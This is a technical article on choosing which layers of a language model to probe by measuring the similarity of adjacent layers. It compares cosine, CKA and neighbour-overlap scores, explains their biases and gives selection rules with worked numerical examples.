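# Choosing which transformer layers to probe by the similarity of adjacent layers

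## Probes, layers and why a choice has to be made

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is false or whether a request is part of a cyberattack. Researchers train probes to find out what information those activations contain, and developers have begun to run them as monitors on deployed systems. A large model has dozens of layers, each with its own activations, so anyone who trains a probe has to choose which layers to use. One proposal is to measure how much the activations change from each layer to the next, keep the layers around the large changes, and drop the rest as redundant.

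### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers at each token position. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it on:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + f_l(h^{(l)})$$

This running vector is called the residual stream. The update $f_l$ has two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier positions, so $f_l$ also depends on their vectors, though the formula omits them. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network, processes each position separately. *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 such layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

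Unrolled over all $L$ layers, the formula says that the final vector is the starting vector plus every update along the way:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(h^{(l)})$$

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers resemble each other unless an update is large compared with the sum so far. This similarity is a reason to suspect that many layers are redundant for probing. Because the updates are added together, what one layer writes also stays in the stream until later layers cancel or outweigh it.

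### Training, scoring and the readout

The usual probe is logistic regression. The language model stays frozen. Each example $i$ supplies one activation vector $h_i$ and a label $y_i$ of 0 or 1, and the probe outputs a probability $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

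The first term penalizes confident wrong answers. The second keeps the weights small, so that a probe with thousands of inputs is less likely to fit noise. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used a typical setup. They trained a standard software library's default logistic regression on up to 10,000 examples, with a fifth of those set aside for validation, and tested it on up to 10,000 more. Some well-known probes are not linear. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a network with three hidden layers, which can pick up information that a linear probe would miss.

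Most work scores probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for false statements gives three false statements scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two true ones 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Chance is 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no", and the two measures can differ widely. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on sentences generated by the model OPT-6.7B, layer 28 gave an accuracy of 0.64 but an AUROC of 0.76. The classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value fitted on held-out sentences, raised the accuracy to 0.71 with no change to the probe.

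A text has many tokens, but a probe of this kind needs one vector per example, so we must also choose a readout, the token position or pooling rule that turns a layer's activations into a single vector. The readout can matter as much as the layer. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions by the model Mistral-7B-Instruct. Using the layer that did best on validation data in each case, they got an AUROC of 0.71 at the last generated token, 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself (the word "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different readout, in which a linear probe averages its score over all the tokens of a prompt. Because the probe is linear, this is the same as scoring the average activation: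 $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w \cdot x_j = w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j$.

"Layer 20" also means different things in different papers. Kramár and colleagues read the residual stream. Jin and colleagues read a normalised copy of it, taken between attention and the MLP in each layer. Orgad and colleagues read the MLP's output, after preliminary experiments showed no significant difference between that, the residual stream and the attention heads. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) likewise reports consistent trends for probes on attention and MLP outputs. These results suggest that the choice matters little for probe scores, but it may matter more for layer similarity. The argument that adjacent layers must look alike applies to the residual stream, which is a running sum of updates. Successive MLP outputs are separate updates and need not resemble each other.

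### Why depth matters

Jin and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at every layer of nine models on nine yes-or-no tasks. The AUROCs for one of those models, the 28-layer Gemma-7B, show how the results differ among four of the tasks. In Cities, the task is to judge whether a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is true. StrategyQA has questions that need several implicit steps of reasoning, Coinflip is about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each flipped it or left it alone, and HateEval is about hate speech in tweets.

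| Depth in Gemma-7B | Cities | StrategyQA | Coinflip | HateEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 67% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 83% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Last layer | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

On Cities, probes work well at almost any layer past the first quarter. On HateEval, the last layer is as good as any, and the first is nearly as good. On the two reasoning tasks, Coinflip and StrategyQA, probe performance peaks about two thirds of the way up the model and then falls, and a last-layer probe on Coinflip is barely better than guessing. Coinflip has only 500 examples, so its individual values are noisy (the dip from 0.71 to 0.65 in the early layers may well be chance), but StrategyQA has 2,290 examples and shows the same rise and fall.

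A falling curve shows that a linear probe recovers the information less well, though the information may still be present. Perhaps larger updates from later layers have obscured it, or later layers have put it in a form that no single direction captures. For someone training a linear probe, the practical result is the same as if the information had been lost.

### How practitioners choose now

The simplest choice is to probe the last layer. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) describes hallucination probes (detectors of made-up or incorrect output) that read the last token at that layer. But probing an earlier layer can be more accurate. When Azaria and Mitchell's classifier labeled statements as true or false on a topic it had not seen in training, it averaged 71% accuracy at the last layer of Llama-2-7B and 83% at layer 16.

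Others use a fixed middle layer. Kramár and colleagues, whose work at Google DeepMind informed the misuse probes now running on user-facing versions of Gemini, say only that they used a layer "from the middle of the model"; they focused on pooling rules and training data. A middle layer is probably a better default than the last one, at least for truthfulness, where Orgad and colleagues found that middle to later layers often did best. But the middle includes many layers, and the best one depends on the task and, as discussed in a later section, on the model.

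The next step up is to probe a sparse grid of layers. Azaria and Mitchell tried layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last of 32. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy rose at each earlier layer, from 0.711 at the last layer through 0.732, 0.762 and 0.806 to 0.830 at layer 16. Layer 12 might have been better still, but they didn't test it. On OPT-6.7B, which also has 32 layers, layer 20 was best for the prepared statements but layer 28 was best for sentences the model had generated, so a layer chosen on one kind of text may not be best for another, even within one model. Azaria and Mitchell had no good explanation for this difference.

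Orgad and colleagues report that they probed all the model's layers and used validation scores to choose one for each token position. However, they often appear as a second example of a grid. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, describe them as testing layers 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 31.

A layer sweep trains and validates a probe at every layer, then keeps the best one. It needs labels, but so does training a single probe, and it makes no assumption about where the information sits. The layer that scores best on the validation data may not be the oracle layer, which is the one that scores best on the test data. Nobody can know the oracle layer in advance, so it can't serve as a selection method, but it is a good benchmark because the gap between its score and a chosen layer's score measures how much performance the choice lost. The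 oracle's score is slightly inflated, since the highest of 32 noisy scores is partly luck. Wang and colleagues use the oracle layer as a benchmark in this way, and their experiments also show how much the choice of layer matters. With the same small MLP probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average AUROC over five question-answering datasets ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 depending only on the rule used to pick the layer.

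### What a full sweep costs

Wang and colleagues say that evaluating every layer in full is impractical because it takes too much computation. This is hard to believe for a model of moderate size, since by their own timings a single training run at all 32 layers took about half a minute. Probing every layer also requires no extra computation from the language model, because one pass over the text produces the activations of all layers. Storing those activations is the larger burden.

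Take a model with 80 layers and 8,192 dimensions, and store each number in two bytes. One token position then needs

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 1.3 MB. With one position per example, 10,000 examples come to 13.1 GB. Keeping five layers instead of 80 cuts this to 0.8 GB.

With a single-token readout, activations from all 80 layers take up 13.1 GB, which fits on a laptop, so storing fewer layers is only a convenience. But some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested learn which tokens to weight, so training them requires activations from every token. At 500 tokens per example, the 80 layers take up 6.6 TB, compared with 0.4 TB for five. A short list of layers is therefore useful to someone who wants to compare readouts as well as layers, or to retrain as new data comes in.

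### Three goals that need different layers

What counts as a good short list depends on what it is for.

Someone building a single detector wants one layer that is the best or close to it. The list of layers can leave out most of the stack or include several near-copies of the same layer, as long as one entry scores about as well as the oracle.

A monitor that combines several layers should use layers whose probes make different mistakes, so near-copies add little. A layer that is mediocre alone may still be worth including. The Alignment Forum post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* describes a design by Zou and colleagues that averages a probe's score across layers to get a lie-detection reading at every token. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* cites a study in which an ensemble over all layers performed best. Probes take very little compute to run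 because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language model doing the same job. The savings from a shorter list therefore come from less storing, moving and retraining.

The last goal, mapping where a property arises, is harder to achieve when layers are skipped. Jin and colleagues define a "jump point" as the first layer at which accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer just below, and express it as a fraction of the model's depth. If accuracy at each layer is 4% higher than at the layer below, no layer counts as a jump point. But if only every fourth layer is probed, accuracy rises by 17% from one probed layer to the next, so the same smooth curve appears to have a jump point. Probing a short list of layers can still show roughly where a property becomes readable,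 but not whether it becomes readable suddenly or gradually between two probed layers.

### The proposal as two claims

Choosing layers by adjacent-layer similarity rests on two separate claims.

Choosing layers by the similarity of adjacent layers can rest on two assumptions. The first is that a sharp change in the representation from one layer to the next marks information a probe can use. If so, layers picked around these changes should give better probes than the same number of evenly spaced layers. The second is that similar layers are interchangeable. Probes trained on each layer in a run of similar layers should then score about the same, so keeping one layer and dropping the others does not lower the best probe's score. The dropped layers should be called redundant only if that score is unchanged, and high similarity is evidence of this but does not prove it.

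Either claim could hold without the other. If similar layers are interchangeable but the sharp changes are uninformative, the sensible rule is to take one layer from every run of similar ones, however uneventful, and not to crowd the list around the boundaries. And neither claim follows from the arithmetic of the residual stream. For a linear probe with fixed weights $w$,

$$w \cdot h^{(l+1)} = w \cdot h^{(l)} + w \cdot f_l(h^{(l)}).$$

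A similarity score compares whole representations, while the probe uses a single direction, $w$. A small update that lies mostly along $w$ can change the probe's output a lot, while a large update at right angles to $w$ leaves it unchanged. There is little direct evidence of how often either happens in real models. The evidence that adjacent-layer similarity is useful comes from other tasks, such as choosing which layers to prune from a model. Wang and colleagues compared seven criteria for choosing a probe layer but did not include adjacent-layer similarity.

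## Measuring how much adjacent layers differ

Both claims rest on a measure of how much the representation changes from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$. It takes a few lines of code to compute, but its value depends on the text, the token position and the similarity score. A careless setup can make eighteen consecutive layers look identical.

### From text to a similarity curve

The procedure needs text but no labels:

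1. Choose a few thousand texts of the kind the probe will run on.
2. Fix the readout, so that each text gives one vector per layer. It should be the readout planned for the probe, because attention moves information between positions, and the stream may change at different depths at different tokens.
3. Run the model over each text and save the residual stream after every layer. Each layer then has a matrix with $n$ rows, one per text, and $d$ columns, one per dimension of the stream.
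4. Centre each matrix by subtracting from every column its mean over the $n$ texts.
5. Compute a similarity score for each pair of adjacent layers and plot it against depth.

A sharp dip in this curve marks a transition, and the run of similar layers between two transitions forms a block.

Centring matters because the vectors at a given layer often share a large common part. Suppose each text's vector is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a text-specific vector of length 1 at right angles to it. If the next layer kept the shared vector but replaced every text-specific vector with an unrelated one, the cosine between the two layers' vectors for a text would be about 0 with centring but 100/101, or about 0.99, without it.

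The scores at both ends of the curve can be unreliable. Chat models usually end every prompt with the same few template tokens, so when only the last token is read, the vector entering the first layer is identical for all texts in most current models. Centring turns these vectors into zeros, which makes the score zero divided by zero. After one layer the vectors differ, but perhaps only slightly. At the last layer, some software libraries apply the model's final normalisation before returning the output, which can create a transition that isn't in the residual stream. *HAWK* (Yang, Rao and Chandra, 2026) describes a way to speed up vision-language models that uses layer similarity to choose which layers a small helper model reads. Its search for boundaries leaves out the first and last layers.

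### Four similarity scores

Write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the centred vectors of text $i$ at layers $l$ and $l+1$, and $X$ and $Y$ for the two centred matrices. The simplest score is the average cosine similarity:

$$S_{\cos} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

It is 1 when every vector keeps its direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. Angular distance turns each cosine into an angle:

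$$d_{\text{ang}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}\right)$$

For a single text, the angle carries the same information as the cosine similarity, but it spreads out cosine values near 1, where adjacent layers tend to lie. For example, cosines of 0.99 and 0.999 look alike on a plot but correspond to angles of 8.1 and 2.6 degrees.

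Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares the relations among texts. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of texts at layer $l$, and $YY^\top$ holds the same for layer $l+1$. CKA is the cosine between these two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks and gave an equivalent form:

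$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The form on the right needs only $d \times d$ matrices, which a program can add up batch by batch.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at which texts are close together. For each text, find the $k$ nearest other texts at each layer, and count the share that appear in both sets:

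$$S_{k\text{NN}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k(x_i)\cap N_k(y_i)\rvert}{k}$$

*How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?* (Dorszewski, Jacobsen et al., 2025) used $k = 8$ neighbours. With $n$ texts, two unrelated layers score $k/(n-1)$ on average, or 0.008 for $k = 8$ and 1,000 texts. The overlap between the same two layers also tends to change as $n$ grows and the neighbours get closer together, so scores are comparable only when $n$ is the same.

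The table shows how each score behaves when layer $l+1$ is a transformed copy of layer $l$. The entries are for centred data, with neighbours found by Euclidean distance.

| Change between the layers | Cosine, angular distance | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vectors shift by the same amount | Same | Same | Same |
| All vectors double in length | Same | Same | Same |
| Each vector's length changes by its own factor | Same | Changes | Changes |
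| All vectors rotate together | Changes | Same | Same |
| Each dimension stretches by its own factor | Changes | Changes | Usually changes |

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately left CKA sensitive to the stretching of individual dimensions. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same result for any two full-rank representations when there are at least as many dimensions as examples. The drawback of CKA's sensitivity is that dimensions with large values affect the score more.

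### When cosine and CKA disagree

Suppose a layer reversed the sign of every number in the residual stream. The cosine similarity with the previous layer would be −1, while CKA and neighbour overlap would both be 1. A probe retrained on the new layer would do just as well as the old one, so CKA is more useful than cosine similarity here. But a transformer layer is unlikely to do this, because it adds an update to the old vector, and that update would have to be exactly −2 times the old vector.

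Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, tested whether residual connections make simple cosine similarity good enough for comparing layers. They trained DeiT-S, a 12-layer image transformer, on two image datasets and compared every layer with the last one by centred cosine and by CKA, and the two curves followed each other closely. They then trained a nine-layer MLP on images of handwritten digits, once with residual connections and once without. The two scores agreed in the network with residual connections. When those connections were removed, CKA no longer tracked the cosine or the accuracy of the final classifier applied to each layer. This fits the explanation that residual connections keep features from rotating between layers.

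This is good evidence that cosine and CKA share a broad trend in a residual network, but weaker evidence that they agree about transitions. Jiang and colleagues show the agreement in plots but don't quantify it. The plots also show similarity to the last layer, which rises over the whole depth of the model. Two scores can agree on that rise and still disagree about a small dip in similarity between adjacent layers.

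Dorszewski and colleagues found some disagreement of this kind. In four speech models with 12 or 24 layers, cosine, CKA and neighbour overlap all showed two blocks, one covering roughly the first two thirds to three quarters of the layers and the other covering the last four or five. CKA and neighbour overlap showed the boundary more clearly than cosine, and neighbour overlap showed further detail inside the blocks. They describe all three scores as unaffected by rotation, but for cosine that holds only if both layers rotate in the same way, which is why Jiang and colleagues needed their experiment. Neither comparison used adjacent layers of a large language model, so it seems wise to compute both cosine and CKA, which takes very little extra compute once the activations are saved.

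### What the residual connection does to the scores

Adjacent layers get high scores partly because of simple addition. Let a layer add an update $u$ to the vector $h$, and let $r = \lVert u\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$ be the relative size of the update. If $u$ is at right angles to $h$, then $h\cdot(h+u) = \lVert h\rVert^2$ and $\lVert h+u\rVert = \lVert h\rVert\sqrt{1+r^2}$, so

$$\cos(h,\,h+u) = \frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert\cdot\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{1+r^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}.$$

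An update 30% as long as the stream therefore gives a cosine of 0.96. Changing the update's direction can lower the cosine only slightly, because for $r<1$ the lowest possible value is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.954 at $r = 0.3$. Centring is only a subtraction, so the same formulas hold for centred vectors and centred updates.

The formula also predicts that similarity rises with depth if the stream's norm grows faster than the updates. Suppose each layer adds an update of length 1, at right angles to everything before it. After $l$ updates the stream has length $\sqrt{l}$, so $r = 1/\sqrt{l}$ and the next cosine is $\sqrt{l/(l+1)}$. That is 0.71 at $l=1$, 0.89 at $l=4$, 0.95 at $l=10$ and 0.98 at $l=30$. If we called every cosine below 0.95 a transition, we would find nine in a row at the bottom of this model and none above, even though every layer does the same amount of work. To check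 a given model, we can compute $u = h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)}$ from the same saved activations and plot $r$ beside the similarity curve to see whether a late plateau reflects small updates or only a long stream.

CKA reacts to an update differently. Suppose the updates go into directions that the stream doesn't yet use and are uncorrelated with it across texts. Let $U$ be the matrix of centred updates. Then $Y^\top Y$ splits into two separate blocks, $X^\top X$ and $U^\top U$, and the formula for CKA reduces to

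$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lVert U^\top U\rVert_F^2\,/\,\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^4}},$$

where the last step also assumes that the variance of the updates is spread over about as many directions as that of the stream. The fourth power makes CKA much less sensitive to small updates:

| Relative size of update, $r$ | Cosine | Angular distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
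| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.03 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 0.09 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.15 | 0.970 |
| 1.0 | 0.707 | 0.25 | 0.707 |

So a cut-off chosen for one score can't be reused for another. Under these assumptions, a cosine of 0.95 means an update a third as long as the stream, while a CKA of 0.95 means an update more than half as long. Real updates won't meet the assumptions exactly, but a CKA of 0.95 or more is not enough by itself to show that a layer did nothing.

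### A few dimensions can decide the score

Yang and colleagues found a more serious problem in SmolVLM-256M, a small vision-language model with 30 layers. From layer 11 onward (counting from 0), a single dimension of the stream carried most of the variance. With that dimension included, linear CKA between every two adjacent layers from 11 to 28 was 1.000. They chose the 32 dimensions with the highest variance across all layers and removed them from every layer, so that every comparison used the same subspace. Their method then placed a boundary between layers 22 and 23, within the range where CKA had shown no differences.

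A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let one dimension have a variance of 1,000 and 500 others a variance of 1 each, so that the large dimension holds two thirds of the total. CKA works with squared variances, where the large dimension contributes 1,000,000 and all the others together contribute 500. Now suppose the next layer leaves the large dimension alone and replaces the other 500 with unrelated values. With plenty of examples,

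$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}500} = 0.9995,$$

which rounds to 1.000, although only one dimension in 501 has survived. If the values are normally distributed, the average cosine in this example is about 0.45. A long run of 1.000s in CKA next to a clearly lower cosine is therefore a sign of a dominant dimension.

A few dimensions can also dominate cosine similarity. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) split the cosine between random pairs of tokens into one term per dimension, for four language models with 768 dimensions each. Between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the result, especially in later layers. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. Removing one dimension from XLNet's last layer almost completely changed which pairs counted as similar, and the new cosines explained only 3% of the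 variance in the old ones. Yet zeroing the dominant dimensions of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's predictions, so a dimension's contribution to the cosine is a poor guide to its importance to the model. The paper compared tokens within one layer, not across adjacent layers, and all four models are old and small. But the cosine between layers is also a sum over dimensions, and the SmolVLM result suggests that newer models have the same problem.

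They also compared remedies by how well the cosines matched human ratings of word similarity afterwards. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance as well as large means. Removing the top principal components (the directions of greatest variance) often worked, but the results depended heavily on how many they removed. Standardising, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, worked most consistently.

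Standardising gives a dimension that holds only noise as much weight as any other. Standardising each layer by its own standard deviations also hides the effect of a layer that mainly rescales dimensions. Removing dimensions avoids both problems but discards whatever those dimensions contain, and the right number to remove is a guess. Yang and colleagues give results only for 32. The curve is worth drawing with 0, 1, 8 and 32 dimensions removed, and again with standardised data, because a dip that appears under only one of these treatments is a poor basis for dropping layers.

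### Outlying tokens and mixed text

A single unusual example can do as much damage as a single unusual dimension. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered two copies of the same representation and moved some of the examples in one copy a long way in a fixed direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the copies approaches

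$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $S$ is the smaller of the two groups (moved or unmoved), $\rho$ is its share of the examples, $\bar{x}_S$ is its original mean, and $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length over all examples. The $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components, and $D$, the participation ratio, estimates how many directions the data effectively span. With 10,000 examples and $D = 50$, moving one example of average length lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.0007, even though the other 9,999 haven't moved.

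An outlier present in both layers has the opposite effect. That example dominates both matrices of inner products, so CKA is close to 1 regardless of how the layers represent the other examples. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced blocks of high CKA in large networks to a few dominant data points.

In language models, the first token is a likely source of unusual vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions respond strongly to position 0 and to full stops. In layers 2–11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two tokens at position 0 was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. An analysis that treats every token as an example, or averages over all of them, includes these unusual vectors.

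This casts some doubt on the sharpest transition that Yang and colleagues report. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CKA is 0.10 between blocks 2 and 3 and at least 0.95 for every adjacent pair from block 3 to block 26. The model may reorganise its representation between blocks 2 and 3, but an outlying token that first appears in block 3 and then persists would produce the same pattern. Yang and colleagues removed 32 dimensions. They also removed all image positions, because hundreds of near-identical image vectors would otherwise dominate, but they don't mention removing the first token. Repeating the comparison without position 0 would show which explanation is right.

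The mix of texts also affects the measurement. If half the inputs are code and half are prose, the difference between the two groups may be the direction of greatest variance in the activations. CKA will then stay high while that difference persists, even if everything within each group changes. Neighbour overlap works better here because a code sample's nearest neighbours will mostly be other code samples. A probe for false statements relies on differences within one kind of text, so its layers should be compared on that kind of text.

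Davari and colleagues also proved that two linearly separable classes can move apart in a direction parallel to the boundary between them, which lowers CKA even though the same linear classifier still separates them with the same margins. So even a real dip in CKA can be irrelevant to a probe.

### Too few examples

With few examples and many dimensions, ordinary linear CKA gives high scores to unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for two random matrices. When both have $d$ columns, as two layers of one transformer do, it simplifies to

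$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1}.$$

For $d = 4{,}096$ this gives 0.89 with 500 examples, 0.50 with 4,096, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. The bias comes from the diagonals of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, whose entries are the squared lengths of the examples. These entries are always positive, so they make the two matrices more similar whatever the examples contain.

The formula applies to data that vary equally in all directions. For other normally distributed data, the participation ratio $D$ replaces $d$, so a layer with $D = 50$ has a floor of only 0.09 with 500 examples. Adjacent layers are usually similar anyway, so a raised floor does harm mainly by making the dips shallower. Because $D$ can change with depth, the floor can also be higher in one part of the model than in another.

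Murphy and colleagues showed the problem on real data by comparing brain recordings with the layers of two image networks. They shuffled the recordings so that they no longer belonged to the right images, and ordinary CKA hardly fell. A debiased version gave about zero for the shuffled recordings and small positive values for some of the correctly matched ones. To compute it, set the diagonal of $K = XX^\top$ to zero and replace each remaining entry with

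$$\tilde{K}_{ij} = K_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{a}K_{ia} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{b}K_{bj} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}.$$

We leave the diagonal at zero, do the same for $YY^\top$, and take the cosine between the two resulting matrices. The score can now range from −1 to 1, and it averages about 0 for unrelated layers. With 10,000 texts, each matrix takes 400 MB in 32-bit numbers. For much larger samples, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a version that also sets the diagonals to zero but works on small batches.

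Debiasing removes the systematic error but not the random error. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models was stable across 500 repeated draws of 10,000 images, while a variant that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000. Neighbour overlap also depends on close neighbours, so it may well need more text than linear CKA.

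### Recommended settings and a repeat-sample check

Nobody seems to have tuned these settings for choosing probe layers, but a reasonable default is to use 5,000 to 10,000 texts from the probe's domain and the same readout as the probe, dropping position 0 if that readout averages over tokens. The next steps are to save the residual stream after every layer, standardise each dimension, and plot debiased linear CKA, centred cosine and the relative update size $r$ against depth, doing all the arithmetic in 32 bits. The plot should also include a second CKA curve, computed from unstandardised activations with the 32 highest-variance dimensions removed. As a control, shuffling the rows of one layer in each pair should bring the score down to about zero. If it doesn't, the code has an error or a handful of examples are dominating the result.

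You can check which dips are real by computing the whole curve on each of 20 random halves of the texts. For an average, the spread between random halves is about the same as the sampling error of the full set, so it gives a usable error bar for each pair of layers. The size of a dip is the gap between a pair's score and the mean score of the pairs on either side. If the gap disappears in several of the 20 halves, or moves to a different layer, the dip is probably noise.

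The halves should contain no repeated examples. The usual bootstrap draws examples with replacement, and two copies of the same text have identical representations at every layer. A bootstrap sample contains about as many of these duplicate pairs as there are entries on the diagonal, so it brings back most of the bias that the debiased score removes.

If the examples are tokens, all the tokens from a document should go into the same half. Yang and colleagues had 11,193 token positions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they came from 48 conversations. For anything that varies by conversation, such as topic or language, the sample size is closer to 48.

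Comparing random halves of one dataset can't show whether a dip in similarity depends on the dataset's style or prompt template, because both halves share them. A second set of texts with different wording and a different template can test this. If a boundary moves by several layers between the two sets, it can't be treated as a fixed property of the model, and the measurement has to be repeated for each kind of text the probe will be used on.

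## From similarity scores to a short list of layers

A selection rule turns the similarity scores into a few layers to probe. The simplest rule is a threshold on adjacent similarity. Researchers have built four others for fine-tuning or for speeding up text generation. Nobody seems to have tested any of the five with probes, so their results are indirect evidence, but some of the tests compare choosing layers by similarity with spacing them evenly.

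### A threshold on adjacent similarity

The inputs are the similarity of every adjacent pair and a cut-off $\tau$.

1. Start a block at layer 1.
2. Move up one layer at a time. If the new layer's similarity to the layer below is at least $\tau$, add it to the current block. Otherwise start a new block there.
3. At the top, return the blocks and keep one layer from each.

Take a model with 12 layers and these similarities:

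| Layers | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 | 10–11 | 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives the blocks {1}, {2–5}, {6–11} and {12}. Any other threshold between 0.71 and 0.91 gives the same blocks. A threshold of 0.965 would give seven blocks, but small measurement errors would change them.

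Real transitions can be much sharper. In *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling*, Miele, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied a 12-layer masked diffusion model, which writes text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. CKA was 0.938 between layers 4 and 5, 0.162 between layers 5 and 6, and close to 1 for every later pair. The drop appeared between the same two layers at all five noise levels they tested. They set no numerical threshold, but almost any threshold would have separated layers 5 and 6.

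They wanted to replace most of the stack with a single shared layer that the model applies repeatedly, and they initialised it with a copy of layer 6. Training loss stayed lower than with random initialisation. This shows that pretrained weights help, but not whether layer 6 was the right choice, because they did not compare it with a copy of layer 9 or 10.

### Small changes add up

The threshold applies only to the similarity of adjacent layers. In the example, every adjacent pair in {6–11} scores at least 0.95, but layers 6 and 11 may have little in common.

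Linear CKA is a cosine between two matrices, so each score corresponds to an angle. The angle between two distant layers can be as large as the sum of the angles along the way, but no larger. Writing $s_j$ for the CKA of layers $j$ and $j+1$, this means

$$\mathrm{CKA}(l,m) \;\ge\; \cos\!\Big(\sum_{j=l}^{m-1}\arccos s_j\Big)$$

as long as the sum is at most 90 degrees. From layer 6 to layer 11 the angles are 16.3, 11.5, 8.1, 14.1 and 18.2 degrees. They add up to 68.1 degrees, whose cosine is 0.37.

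The worst case occurs when every layer moves the representation further in the same direction, gradually replacing one arrangement of the texts with another. If each layer's change is instead unrelated to all the earlier ones, the cosines multiply, and layers 6 and 11 have a similarity of 0.86. If later changes undo earlier ones, their similarity could even be 1. The adjacent scores are the same in all three cases. In the worst case, eight steps of 0.98 are enough to reach a completely unrelated representation.

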